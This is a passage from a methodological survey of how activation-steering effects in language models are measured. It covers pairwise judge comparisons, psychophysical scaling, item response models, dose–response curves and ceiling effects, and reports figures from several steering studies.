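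With ordinary difference-of-averages vectors, steered answers won 55.2 per cent of comparisons on the target value and 49.4 per cent on the other three, a net effect of 5.9 points after rounding. The researchers corrected the mix of vectors so that steering towards one value no longer pushed along the directions of the others. The win rate rose to 56.8 per cent on the target value and fell to 42.9 per cent on the others, which raised the net effect to 14.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the lower win rate on the other three values.

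Single verdicts were much less stable than these averages. When GPT-4o judged answers to 50 of the questions again, its verdicts gave the corrected method a net effect of 15.4 points, compared with 15.3 from DeepSeek's. But the two judges agreed on only 59 per cent of individual comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.39. The close match on the corrected method was also partly luck, since the judges' figures for another method were 1.5 and 8.1 points.

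The researchers also asked people to judge 240 of the comparisons. The majority human verdict agreed with DeepSeek's at a kappa of 0.51, and the three people who judged every item agreed with one another at 0.41. The 0.51 isn't directly comparable with the 0.39 between model judges, because it comes from a different and much smaller set of items, and a majority of several people is less noisy than a single judge. The researchers left out a fifth person whose answers were almost unrelated to those of the other people and DeepSeek. This may have been sensible, but removing someone who disagrees with the model judge raises the measured agreement between people and the model.

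People also differed from DeepSeek on what the correction improved. They picked the steered answer for the target value in 33 per cent of comparisons with the correction and 15 per cent without it, a larger gain than DeepSeek found. For the other values, they picked it in 14 per cent with the correction and 12 per cent without, so the correction did not make them pick it less often. These rates count ties as losses, so they could miss some of the reduction in spillover, but they do not confirm it.

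### "Which is better?" or one question per attribute

| Study | Judge | What the judge compared | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | GPT-oss-120B | Strengths of one method, plus two unsteered baselines | Which is better, counting trait and coherence |
| *Psychological Steering in LLMs* | Five people | Different methods, and intensities of one method | Which shows more of the emotion; which is more fluent |
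| Pan and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat, with people as a check | Steered and unsteered answers | Which places more emphasis on a named value |

An overall question lets each judge decide how much each attribute matters. R2 has far more about the bridge than R1 and slightly worse prose, and both answer the request. A judge who likes the bridge may prefer R2 in 75 per cent of comparisons, while a judge who dislikes clumsy sentences may prefer it in 25 per cent, even if the two agree completely about what the texts contain. The 191-point gap therefore reflects the first judge's priorities as well as the answers, and a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

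Herbster and colleagues' tournament ratings contain a hidden weighting of this kind. With the absolute scores, they used an explicit rule to choose a steering strength, taking the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the well-behaved baseline's coherence. A reader who thinks 90 per cent is too lax can apply a different threshold to the same scores, but can't do this with the tournament results because each verdict already combines the trait with coherence.

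A single verdict on overall quality can hide a trade-off between emotion and fluency. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, raising the strength of one kind of vector from 3 to 5 increased the share of answers that GPT-4o matched to the target emotion from 50.3 to 74.5 per cent, but reduced fluency from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A games company might accept the rougher prose for an angry character, but a bank probably wouldn't accept it for a chatbot. Separate questions about emotion and fluency give both companies results they can use.

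The overall question does have advantages. It takes one call instead of several, and it lets the judge penalise a fault that is not on anyone's list of attributes, such as a wrong oven temperature in the bread recipe. When the judges are the people who will use the system, the developer may want to learn how they weigh the attributes. It is harder to see why a model judge's priorities should decide which output is better.

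Asking about one attribute at a time still leaves some ambiguity. Pan and colleagues took 50 pairs of corrected and uncorrected answers, chosen so that neither method had a built-in advantage, and gave DeepSeek the same question in three wordings. It picked the corrected answer in 40 per cent of pairs when asked which placed more emphasis on the value, and in 48 per cent when asked which expressed the value more strongly. When told that one answer prioritised the value more and asked which, it picked the corrected one in 66 per cent. With 50 pairs, the gap between 40 and 48 could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 40 and 66. A study that used only one of these wordings could have favoured either method, depending on which wording it used.

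### Winning against a bad answer

The rambling R3 would win almost every comparison with the incoherent R4 and still be useless as a recipe, so researchers usually add anchors, which are outputs whose quality they already know. The two unsteered baselines in Herbster and colleagues' tournaments can serve as anchors. Their average honesty scores on one model were 93 and 24, so a steering strength rated near the upper baseline has restored most of the honest behaviour.

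The unsteered answer is a natural baseline for measuring side effects, because a win rate near 50 per cent means that steering has done little harm. Herbster and colleagues steered a model away from toxicity and compared its answers to ordinary requests with those of the unsteered model. When they steered with a fixed vector, the win rate was 37 per cent at strength 1, 6 per cent at strength 3 and 1 per cent at strength 4. In a separate test on prompts that invite abuse, the same method at strength 3 scored 90.5 out of 100 for coherence. The two tests used different layers and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other, but the coherence score alone would not have revealed the damage.

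An anchor is most useful when it is close in quality to the answers under test. When an answer wins or loses almost every comparison, a single verdict can change its rating a lot. For example, an answer that wins 2 comparisons in 100 instead of 1 gains about 122 Elo points. An answer that wins none has no finite score, so the program has to add an artificial fraction of a win or pull extreme scores towards the middle. The unsteered recipe is therefore a poor anchor for the concept. It contains no bridge, so R1, R2 and R3 would all beat it nearly every time, and the results would barely separate them. A better set of anchors would include answers with a little, a moderate amount and a lot of bridge. If researchers also rate the anchors on a fixed scale, they can estimate the absolute level of the other answers from their positions among the anchors.

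### The number of pairs

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, so doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of judgements. With AxBench's 14 strengths, that means 1,365,000 judgements for each method at each layer, compared with 210,000 ratings.

How serious this is depends on whether a model or people do the judging. Pan and colleagues paid about $0.10 per 1,000 model calls. At that price, judging the whole set would cost about $137 with one call per comparison, or about $410 with three calls to allow a majority vote. If people each judged 200 comparisons, as in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, the study would need 6,825 people.

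Human studies, at least, need a sparse design, in which judges see only some of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model can handle this as long as a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other. If judges compare weak strengths only with weak ones and strong only with strong, no amount of data will show how the two groups compare. Comparing each of the 14 strengths only with its neighbours takes 13 pairs, but errors build up along the chain, so the gap between the weakest and the strongest is the least certain. Comparing each strength only with the unsteered answer takes 14 pairs and keeps every chain short. Pan and colleagues did this in their main experiment, comparing every method with the same unsteered answers and never directly with another method. But two methods that both easily beat the unsteered answers may be hard to tell apart, so it makes sense to add some direct comparisons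 between methods that perform similarly.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Careless judging is one cause: a judge who picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. But a careful judge can produce one too. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer that is better on more of the three usual attributes, and has to compare these:

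| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of concept, instruction following and fluency. B beats A on instruction following and fluency, C beats B on concept and fluency, and A beats C on concept and instruction following. The judge has applied the rule without a mistake, but the Bradley–Terry model will give all three answers the same score, as if the judge could not tell them apart. Asking about each criterion separately avoids this kind of cycle, since the judge would rank the answers A, C, B for concept and B, A, C for instruction following.

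Cycles are also a useful warning sign because researchers can count them without human labels. In Qian and colleagues' tests on summaries, judges whose preferences formed fewer cycles tended to be less noisy according to their model (a correlation of 0.90) and to agree better with human scores (0.72). Giving these judges more weight improved the pooled ranking only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. But consistent preferences aren't necessarily valid, since a judge who always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

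Some cycles arise only because the judge has to choose between answers that are practically equal, and allowing ties removes many of these. In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, 49.5 per cent of verdicts were ties. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, so researchers usually either count a tie as half a win for each side or drop it, and the choice can change the size of a gap considerably. If a steered answer wins 32 comparisons, loses 18 and ties 50, counting half-wins gives a win rate of 57 per cent and a gap of 49 Elo points, while dropping the ties gives 64 per cent and 100 points.

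## The case for psychophysical scaling

Psychophysics is the study of how physical quantities relate to their perceived magnitudes. When someone turns up a loudspeaker, for example, an engineer can measure the extra power, but only a listener can report how much louder the music seems. The physical quantity is called the stimulus, and the curve that links it to its perceived magnitude is called the scaling function. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019) traces the attempt to measure sensation to a book the physicist Gustav Fechner published in 1860.

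Psychophysical scaling suits steering well because the researcher can set the steering strength exactly and use it as the stimulus. The response is how strongly a reader perceives the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe. The full curve relating the two would show the strength at which readers start to notice the concept and the strength beyond which they notice no further increase. An average concept score gives the height of this curve at only one strength, in units of uncertain size, and a win rate compares only two strengths.

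The curve is unlikely to be a straight line. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory's prediction of an S-shaped curve by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and having a model judge mark the concept as present or absent. The share marked "present" mostly followed that curve, so the same increase in strength can have a large effect in the middle and almost none near either end. In psychophysical terms this is a detection experiment. It measures the strength at which the concept appears in half the answers, but not how much of the concept an answer contains, because a stray remark about the bridge and a recipe rewritten around it both count as "present".

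### From choices to distances

In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn choices between two items into distances on a latent scale. Researchers mostly use its simplest version, Case V. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) explains this version for judgements of image quality.

Suppose a judge reads answer A and forms an impression of how much bridge it contains. This impression varies from judge to judge and from one reading to the next. Case V assumes that impressions of answers A and B follow bell curves with means μA and μB and the same standard deviation σ. The judge picks A whenever the impression of A is stronger than the impression of B.

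If the two impressions are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μA − μB and its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Solving for the distance gives

μA − μB = σ√2 · Φ⁻¹(P)

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk regard the choice between Case V and the Bradley–Terry model as a matter of taste.

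Nobody can observe σ directly, so researchers choose a value that makes the unit convenient. They usually let one unit stand for a 75 per cent preference, halfway between guessing and certainty. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.6745, so σ√2 must be 1 / 0.6745, or 1.4826. For a 90 per cent preference, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.2816, so the distance is 1.4826 × 1.2816, or 1.90 units.

| Share who pick A | Distance in units |
|---|---|
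| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 |
| 99% | 3.45 |

On a Bradley–Terry scale with the same unit, a 90 per cent win rate corresponds to a difference of exactly 2 units, because odds of 9 to 1 are the square of odds of 3 to 1. The two models differ noticeably only when one answer wins nearly every time.

### What one unit means

Many researchers call this unit a just-noticeable difference, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk think the name is misleading. In their example, one photograph is spoiled by blur and another by noise. Anyone can see the difference, but people may find the two equally bad. A quality experiment measures how bad the pictures are, so they call the unit a just-objectionable difference. It is the gap in quality at which 75 per cent of people prefer one picture to the other.

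The distinction matters even more for steered text. Two answers written at the same steering strength will rarely match word for word, so any reader can see that they differ. It is more useful to test whether readers can tell which answer is better, or which has more of the bridge. The arithmetic is the same for both judgments, although the word "objectionable" only suits judgments of quality.

A unit defined this way is easy to explain to someone who has never seen the rubric. If raising the steering strength from 4 to 5 lowers quality by half a unit, about 63 per cent of readers will prefer the weaker setting. A drop of 0.2 on a fluency scale from 0 to 2 can't be converted into a preference rate like this. As with Elo points, though, the size of the unit depends on how noisy the judges are.

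The deeper objection is that Fechner's and Thurstone's methods both measure how reliably people can tell two things apart, which is at best an indirect guide to how different the two things seem. Fechner built his scale by adding up just-noticeable differences, assuming that each one was an equal step in sensation. Haghiri and colleagues report that critics have attacked this assumption since the nineteenth century, and that Thurstone's scale faces the same complaint.

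Steering can produce a case of this kind. Suppose that at some strength half the answers are openly evil and the other half are no different from unsteered ones, and readers pick the more evil answer when each is paired with an unsteered one. The evil answers win every time and the ordinary ones win half the time, so the steered answers win 75 per cent of comparisons overall, which is exactly one unit. The result would be the same whether the evil answers were slightly nasty or monstrous. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar split in one condition, where nearly all the evil scores must have been close to 0 or close to 100. Case V's bell curve describes such a mixture poorly. Researchers can avoid the problem by scaling individual answers and then looking at how they are spread at each strength, but this takes many more comparisons.

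### When every judge agrees

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example in which people compare each pair of three conditions 30 times. The second condition beats the first 27 times, which gives a distance of 1.90 units. The third beats the second 23 times, which gives a distance of 1.08. The third beats the first all 30 times, which gives an infinite distance because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

This can't be right, because the first two distances add up to only 2.98 units. At that distance the model predicts a 97.8 per cent preference, so 30 judgements would be unanimous about half the time even though the gap is finite.

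Some researchers drop unanimous pairs, but these tend to have the largest gaps, and in simulations the remaining distances came out too small. Others cap every distance at, for example, 3 units, which also introduces bias. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model, works better because the 27 and the 23 then help constrain the third condition's score. However, a wider gap always makes a unanimous vote more probable, so unanimous pairs still push the scores apart. When Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with true scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the estimates were too far apart on average.

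Their repair is a prior, a curve that describes which distances are plausible before the program settles on any one of them. They build it from the experiment itself:

1. For each pair of conditions, they work out how well every possible distance would explain the votes.
2. Where the votes were unanimous, they substitute the nearest result that was not. A vote of 30 to 0 becomes 29 to 1, for which the best distance is 2.72 units.
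3. They average these curves over all the pairs and add a small constant, so that no distance is ruled out.
4. They multiply the likelihood of each pair's votes by the result.

Beyond a certain point, a larger gap barely raises the probability of a unanimous vote but is much less plausible under the prior, so the best estimate is finite. In the simulations, the prior removed much of the bias and helped most when there were few observers. However, the estimated distance for a unanimous pair depends partly on the prior, so readers should not put much weight on whether it is 3 units or 4.

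In a steering study, it is better to choose strengths close enough together that readers sometimes disagree about which answer has more of the bridge. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that the estimates became unreliable when neighbouring conditions were more than about 2 units apart, the distance at which one condition is preferred 91 per cent of the time.

When the gaps between items have to be large, researchers can ask participants to compare the differences between them. In the method of triads, a participant sees three items and decides which of two is more similar to the third. Haghiri and colleagues describe an experiment with eight pictures of a dotted surface tilted at different angles. For steering, a reader could see a recipe with a moderate amount of bridge content and decide whether it is closer to one with a little or one with a lot. If readers split evenly, the moderate recipe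 lies halfway between the other two in perceived amount, even if readers can easily tell all three apart.

The standard way to analyse triads, maximum likelihood difference scaling, assumes that the perceived amount always rises with the stimulus and varies along a single dimension. Neither assumption is safe for steered outputs, because Wu and colleagues saw the concept rise and then fall when they steered early layers, and strongly steered outputs differ from weakly steered ones in fluency as well as in concept. Haghiri and colleagues propose ordinal embedding, in which a program places the items as points in a space so that the distances between them agree with the participants' answers. This method needs neither assumption, and in their tests it matched the standard method where the perceived amount did rise along one dimension. By their rule of thumb, 15 stimuli in two dimensions need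 about 120 questions.

### Asking for the magnitude itself

In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens used a more direct method called magnitude estimation. People give each stimulus a number, and the ratios between their numbers should match the ratios between their sensations. If the first sound is rated 100 and the next seems twice as loud, the listener answers 200. Rating steered text this way would produce a ratio scale, which scores of 0, 1 and 2 do not provide.

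The method works only if people report numbers in proportion to what they perceive, and Roger Shepard objected in 1981 that they may not. They may apply an unknown transformation to the sensation before reporting a number. Suppose a reader's numbers double when the steering strength goes up fourfold. The perceived amount of bridge may have doubled and the reader reported it correctly, or it may have gone up fourfold and the reader, who dislikes large numbers, reported the square root. The numbers fit both accounts. Any increasing transformation preserves the order of the answers, but not necessarily their ratios, which were the reason for using the method.

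Rank-based magnitude estimation, introduced for text generation as RankME in 2018, gives raters a common starting point. They see the outputs of several systems alongside a reference text with a fixed value, and score each output relative to that reference. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared this method with three other designs, using unsteered replies from three dialogue systems to 50 Reddit conversations. The human-written reply had a value of 100, and raters scored the systems' replies from 0 to 999. Each design had its own group of 40 crowd workers. The table shows the intraclass correlation for agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly.

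| Design | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point rating | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Magnitude, reference always 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude, reference value set by a formula | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The 0.95 did not reach the significance level that the other figures met, so coherence is the safer comparison. The groups also differed in experience. Only 7 of the 40 people in the fixed-reference group had evaluated dialogue systems before, compared with 15 in the six-point group, and experienced raters were less consistent in every design. But among newcomers alone, agreement on coherence was 0.92 with the fixed reference and 0.75 with six points, so experience doesn't explain the difference in agreement.

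More worryingly, the same study found a correlation between readability and coherence of just 0.10 on the six-point scale but 0.79 with the fixed reference. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, in which raters rely too heavily on the number they have been given. Raters who start from 100 for both attributes and adjust both by similar amounts will agree with one another, but their scores will reveal little about either attribute. Anchoring would be a problem for steering, where separate scores are meant to show the concept rising while fluency falls.

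### Turning ratings into a latent scale

Researchers who already have ordinary ratings can put them on a latent scale too. One way is the graded response model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each text a latent amount θ of the attribute, and describes the judge by how that amount turns into scores:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the amount at which the judge is equally likely to score below k and to score k or more. The discrimination a describes how sharply the scores change with the amount.

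A concept scale from 0 to 2 has two thresholds, b₁ and b₂. Suppose that b₁ is −1, b₂ is 1.5 and the slope a is 2. A text with concept strength θ = 0 then has an 88 per cent chance of scoring at least 1 and a 5 per cent chance of scoring 2, so the judge will give it a 1 in about 83 per cent of readings. The score of 1 covers the 2.5 units between the thresholds, which is wide enough to include recipes that differ greatly in how much they mention the bridge. The graded response model estimates the width of each step instead of assuming that all steps are equal, but this requires several ratings of each text, from different judges or different prompts.

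Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted the model to seven model judges' ratings of unsteered summaries, dialogues and answers, as well as images. Each judge used an original prompt and three trivial edits of it, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each text had the same θ under all four prompts, but each prompt had its own thresholds and discrimination. For every judge and criterion, the researchers calculated the share of variation in θ that reflects real differences between texts, and they wanted at least 0.7. They also calculated how much the judge's use of the scale varied between the four prompts, and they wanted no more than 0.1.

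No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues used for AxBench, scored 0.89 on the first measure when it rated the fluency of summaries, but 0.60 on the second. GPT-4o scored 0.90 and 0.06 on the same task. GPT-4o-mini was excellent at judging relevance, with 0.93 and 0.04, so the weakness is specific to GPT-4o-mini rating fluency. This is still a concern, because fluency is one of AxBench's three attributes, and a few typing errors in a prompt should not change what a fluency score means.

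Choi and colleagues also fitted the model to human ratings of the texts. For summary coherence, every judge's latent scores rose along with the human scores, but at different rates. The judges ranked the summaries roughly correctly but got the size of the differences between them wrong, an error that rescaling can correct.

Rasch measurement is a stricter relative of the graded response model. In the version with several kinds of influence, called many-facet, the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

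log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − s − τₖ

Here θ is again the parameter for the text, δ is the difficulty of the question, s is the severity of the judge and τₖ is the height of the step from k − 1 to k. Because severity is a separate term, a judge who is harsh on everything no longer makes the texts look worse. But all judges share the same slope, so the model corrects for severity but not for how widely each judge spreads the marks. A graded response model with a separate discrimination parameter for each judge corrects for both. Users of Rasch models accept the shared slope on principle. If the ratings don't fit, they look for a fault in the questions or the judges rather than change the model.

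In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They compared the models with an unusually good human scale, built from ten questions and 11,143 annotators. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they flagged comments more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). A steering researcher who replaces an old judge with a newer one may therefore shift every score.

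One severity figure per judge model did not fully account for the ratings. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's general severity predicted. The models readily called a comment hate speech overall but less readily said that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the less capable models significantly more severe, and reduced GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings by a factor of 1.84.

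The rating steps were sometimes out of order. On the question about violence, the threshold for a higher rating was in places below the threshold for the rating beneath it, so some of the middle ratings did not work as middle ratings. Yet the models agreed well with one another on this question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so agreement statistics would not have revealed the fault. A judge whose ratings of steered text jump from "no evil" to "extremely evil" might have the same problem, although the answers themselves may also change abruptly.

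For steering, these models are useful mainly because they can link studies that used different judges. If two judges rate a shared set of answers, a researcher can use the overlap to estimate how severe each judge is and put the rest of their ratings on one scale. Image researchers have done this by hand. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe a well-known collection of picture ratings gathered in seven sessions, each covering only one type of distortion. The sessions' scales did not match, so the researchers who built the collection had to run eight more experiments, in which people rated some of the pictures again, to align the scales.

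### Potency and maximum effect

With a response scale in hand, a researcher can measure the response at many strengths and fit a curve. Pharmacologists do the same with drugs and call the result a dose–response curve. A common form is

r(α) = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) · αʰ / (αʰ + mʰ)

where r₀ is the unsteered response, r_max is the level at which the curve flattens out, m is the strength that produces half the full effect, and h sets the steepness. The value of m measures potency, and a potent vector has a low m. The difference r_max − r₀ is the maximum effect, or efficacy.

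Two invented vectors show why the distinction matters. Vector A has a maximum of 60 points and reaches half of that at strength 2, while vector B has a maximum of 90 points and reaches half of that at strength 6. Both start from zero and have h equal to 2.

| Steering strength | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 18 |
| 12 | 58 | 72 |

Researchers who tested only strength 3 would find A more than twice as effective as B, while those who tested only strength 12 would find B more effective. Both measurements are correct, but neither shows whether the vectors differ in potency, maximum effect or both.

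*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found this problem in real data. It compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which are models that use tools over several turns. Earlier studies had divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength and treated the ratio as a fixed property of the model. Pinto measured both effects across a range of strengths. In all five cases he could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 10.05 to 0.84. Similar ratios could also come from opposite changes. At one strength each, Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 1.00 and Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 1.04, but to reach half the effect, the agent needed more strength than chat in Llama and much less in Qwen.

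Potency can be compared across models using ratios of m, the strength needed to reach half the effect, but not using differences in m. The strength multiplies a vector whose length is arbitrary, so doubling that length halves m without changing the output. In Pinto's tests, moving from chat to an agent lowered m by 886 for Gemma-3-12B and by 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but both agents reached half the effect at about 62 per cent of the strength needed in chat.

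A fitted curve can also be badly wrong when the text becomes incoherent at high strengths. With OLMo-2-7B in an agent, the response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43, after the output had lost its coherence. The program fitted the descending part and put the midpoint at 37, which made the agent seem to need 20 more units of strength than chat. Measured directly from where the response first passed the halfway mark, the agent needed 3.6 fewer units. Pinto excluded the case, which would otherwise have been his largest positive result. Such errors are less likely with the procedure that Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest for choosing a strength, which is to find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then search only below it for the setting that expresses the concept most with an acceptable loss of quality.

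### Requesting a dose

With a dose–response curve, one can choose the level of a trait and look up the steering strength that produces it. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy, humour and apathy.

Their method trains a small network that shifts a model's activations according to a written description of the trait. A number called flow time sets how far the shift goes, so it acts as the steering strength. Calibration comes after the training:

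1. The steered model answers ten questions for each trait, at 13 strengths from zero upwards.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100.
3. A program fits a curve to the average scores. The curve may rise or stay level but never fall, which smooths out small reversals caused by chance.
4. The user requests an average score, and the program finds the lowest strength at which the curve reaches it. It rejects a request outside the measured range.

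The researchers then requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait and tested the chosen strengths on ten new questions. The last column counts requests that were within range with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

| Model | Requests within range, of 28 | Average miss, in points | Within range and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 | 20 |
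| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 | 13 |

Gemma has the smallest average miss, but it could attempt only half the requests. Some were out of range because the unsteered model was already above them. Optimism had only one reachable level on each model. Qwen's average sycophancy scores for the four requested levels were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Its worst result was for hallucination, where a request for 80 produced 61.3.

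These are averages, and single answers can be far from the requested level. In one of the researchers' examples, a user suggests that modern architecture lacks charm. After further training of Qwen's network, one answer at each of the four levels scored 0, 26.6, 78.4 and 84.0 for sycophancy. The first called the question nuanced, and the last opened with "Oh, absolutely!" The request for 60 produced an answer almost as sycophantic as the request for 80.

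A raw strength setting is hard to interpret on its own because the strength needed for a given score varies between models and between versions of the same model. A sycophancy score of 40 required a flow time of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. Further training lowered the flow time needed for a score of 60 on Qwen from 1.49 to 0.87. A calibration curve is therefore valid only for one trait on one version of one model, and has to be measured again after an update.

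Jin and colleagues also calibrated an ordinary difference-of-averages vector in the same way. To check the comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna score both methods on 17 requests that the methods shared on Llama. All three judges found the new method's answers more coherent, by 11.7 to 16.1 points. None found a clear difference in how closely the two methods hit the requested level, although some judges refused to score some answers, which may have affected this result. The new network therefore produces more coherent text, but much of the accuracy seems to come from calibration, which would also work with a simpler vector.

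Persona Dosing solves half of the psychophysical problem by converting strength into trait scores, but those scores are still absolute ratings from a model judge. Nobody has shown that readers would perceive a step from 40 to 60 as equal to a step from 60 to 80. The researchers could replace the 0–100 scores with distances based on readers' choices and keep the rest of the procedure.

### A scale built on human readers

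None of the steering studies described so far has built a full psychophysical scale from human judgements. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* came closest by having five members of its research team compare answers steered at different intensities. Such a scale could be built from the resulting win rates, but five raters are too few for a dependable one. In the simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, errors could be very large with fewer than 20 observers.

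The experiment could take as few as 2,200 comparisons. Suppose that researchers choose seven strengths between no steering and the point where the text breaks down, and compare each with its nearest neighbour and the next one along. That makes 11 pairs, so with ten requests, each of 20 readers makes 110 comparisons. If the readers say both which answer has more of the bridge and which is better written, the researchers get two curves over the same strengths, one for the concept gained and one for the quality lost. A cheap trial with a model judge could help the researchers choose the strengths so that neighbours are neither indistinguishable nor obviously different.

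The harder problem is that the scale would apply to only one vector in one model. A company that updates its model every few months would have to bring the readers back each time, or use a model judge that it had checked against their judgments.

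## Ceiling effects, ties and the choice of rating scale

A trait score may stop rising as steering strength increases because the model cannot express any more of the trait, because the scale has no higher score, or because the judge does not use the highest scores. All three produce the same flat line on a graph, but the first calls for a better vector, the second for a longer scale and the third for a different judge.

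To find the cause, researchers can pair answers from two steering strengths where the ratings level off and ask readers which answer shows more of the trait. If readers split about evenly, they can't notice any effect of the extra strength, so the limit is in the model or the vector. If they mostly pick the answer with stronger steering, the trait is still increasing but the ratings don't reflect it. A second judge can then rate the same answers with the same prompt.

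| Limit | Ratings on the flat stretch | Pairwise comparison | Second judge, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Level, at any height | About even | Also level |
| Scale | Nearly all at the top score | Stronger steering wins | Also nearly all at the top |
| Judge | Bunched on a few values, at the top or below it | Stronger steering wins | More spread out |

The judge must compare the answers only on how strongly they show the trait, not on overall quality. A researcher can also write a text that shows more of the trait than any steered answer and add it to the batch. If it scores higher than the rest, the steered answers had not reached the highest score the judge would give.

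### Traits that start near the top

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards ten personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini score each trait from 0 to 100. Five of the traits show how much the results depend on the starting point.

| Trait | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
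| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Reversing the vector for "dependable" lowers the score by nearly 25 points, so the vector clearly has an effect, but steering forwards doesn't raise the score. Feng and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and attribute it to training, which already makes the model dependable. They report that several judges from different organisations confirmed the pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini also gave "outgoing" 97.7, so it does use scores above 94, which is weak evidence that the limit lies in the model rather than the rating scale. But each trait has its own rubric, and only a comparison of the "dependable" answers at strengths 0 and 2 would show which explanation is right.

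"Self-interested" is a different case, because almost 80 points of the scale remain unused. Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores to safety training. "Careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2, so the low scores are not simply due to the judge avoiding high scores for bad traits. However, the self-interest score was still rising at the highest strength tested, and the last increase was larger than the one before it. The score may rise further at strength 3, if the text stays coherent.

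Ranking vectors by points gained would therefore partly rank the traits by their starting scores. Dividing each gain by the points available adjusts for this, but it magnifies noise for traits that start near the top of the scale. By this measure, "compassionate" gained 6.3 of a possible 9.2 points, or 68 per cent, and "outgoing" gained 96 per cent. "Calm" had only 3.9 points to gain, so an error of one point would change its result by 26 percentage points.

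### Fluency and instruction following can only fall

Most language models write fluent, relevant answers without steering. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 500 difficult user requests and rate its own unsteered answers from 0 to 5. The average, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4. The model may have rated its own work generously, but Steen and Markert (2021) had already decided against testing fluency in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* because many summarising systems wrote too well for raters to tell them apart.

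When the unsteered score is already at the maximum, steering can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the scale could not register the slight improvements that Yang and colleagues sometimes found under weak steering. More seriously, the top score can hide the first signs of damage. AxBench's top fluency score, 2, allows minor flaws, so a text can go from flawless to slightly clumsy without losing a point. A fluency score that stays level at low steering strengths is therefore weak evidence that the steering is harmless. Comparing the steered answer with the unsteered one, as Herbster and colleagues did for ordinary requests, is a more sensitive check.

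### Judges that bunch their scores

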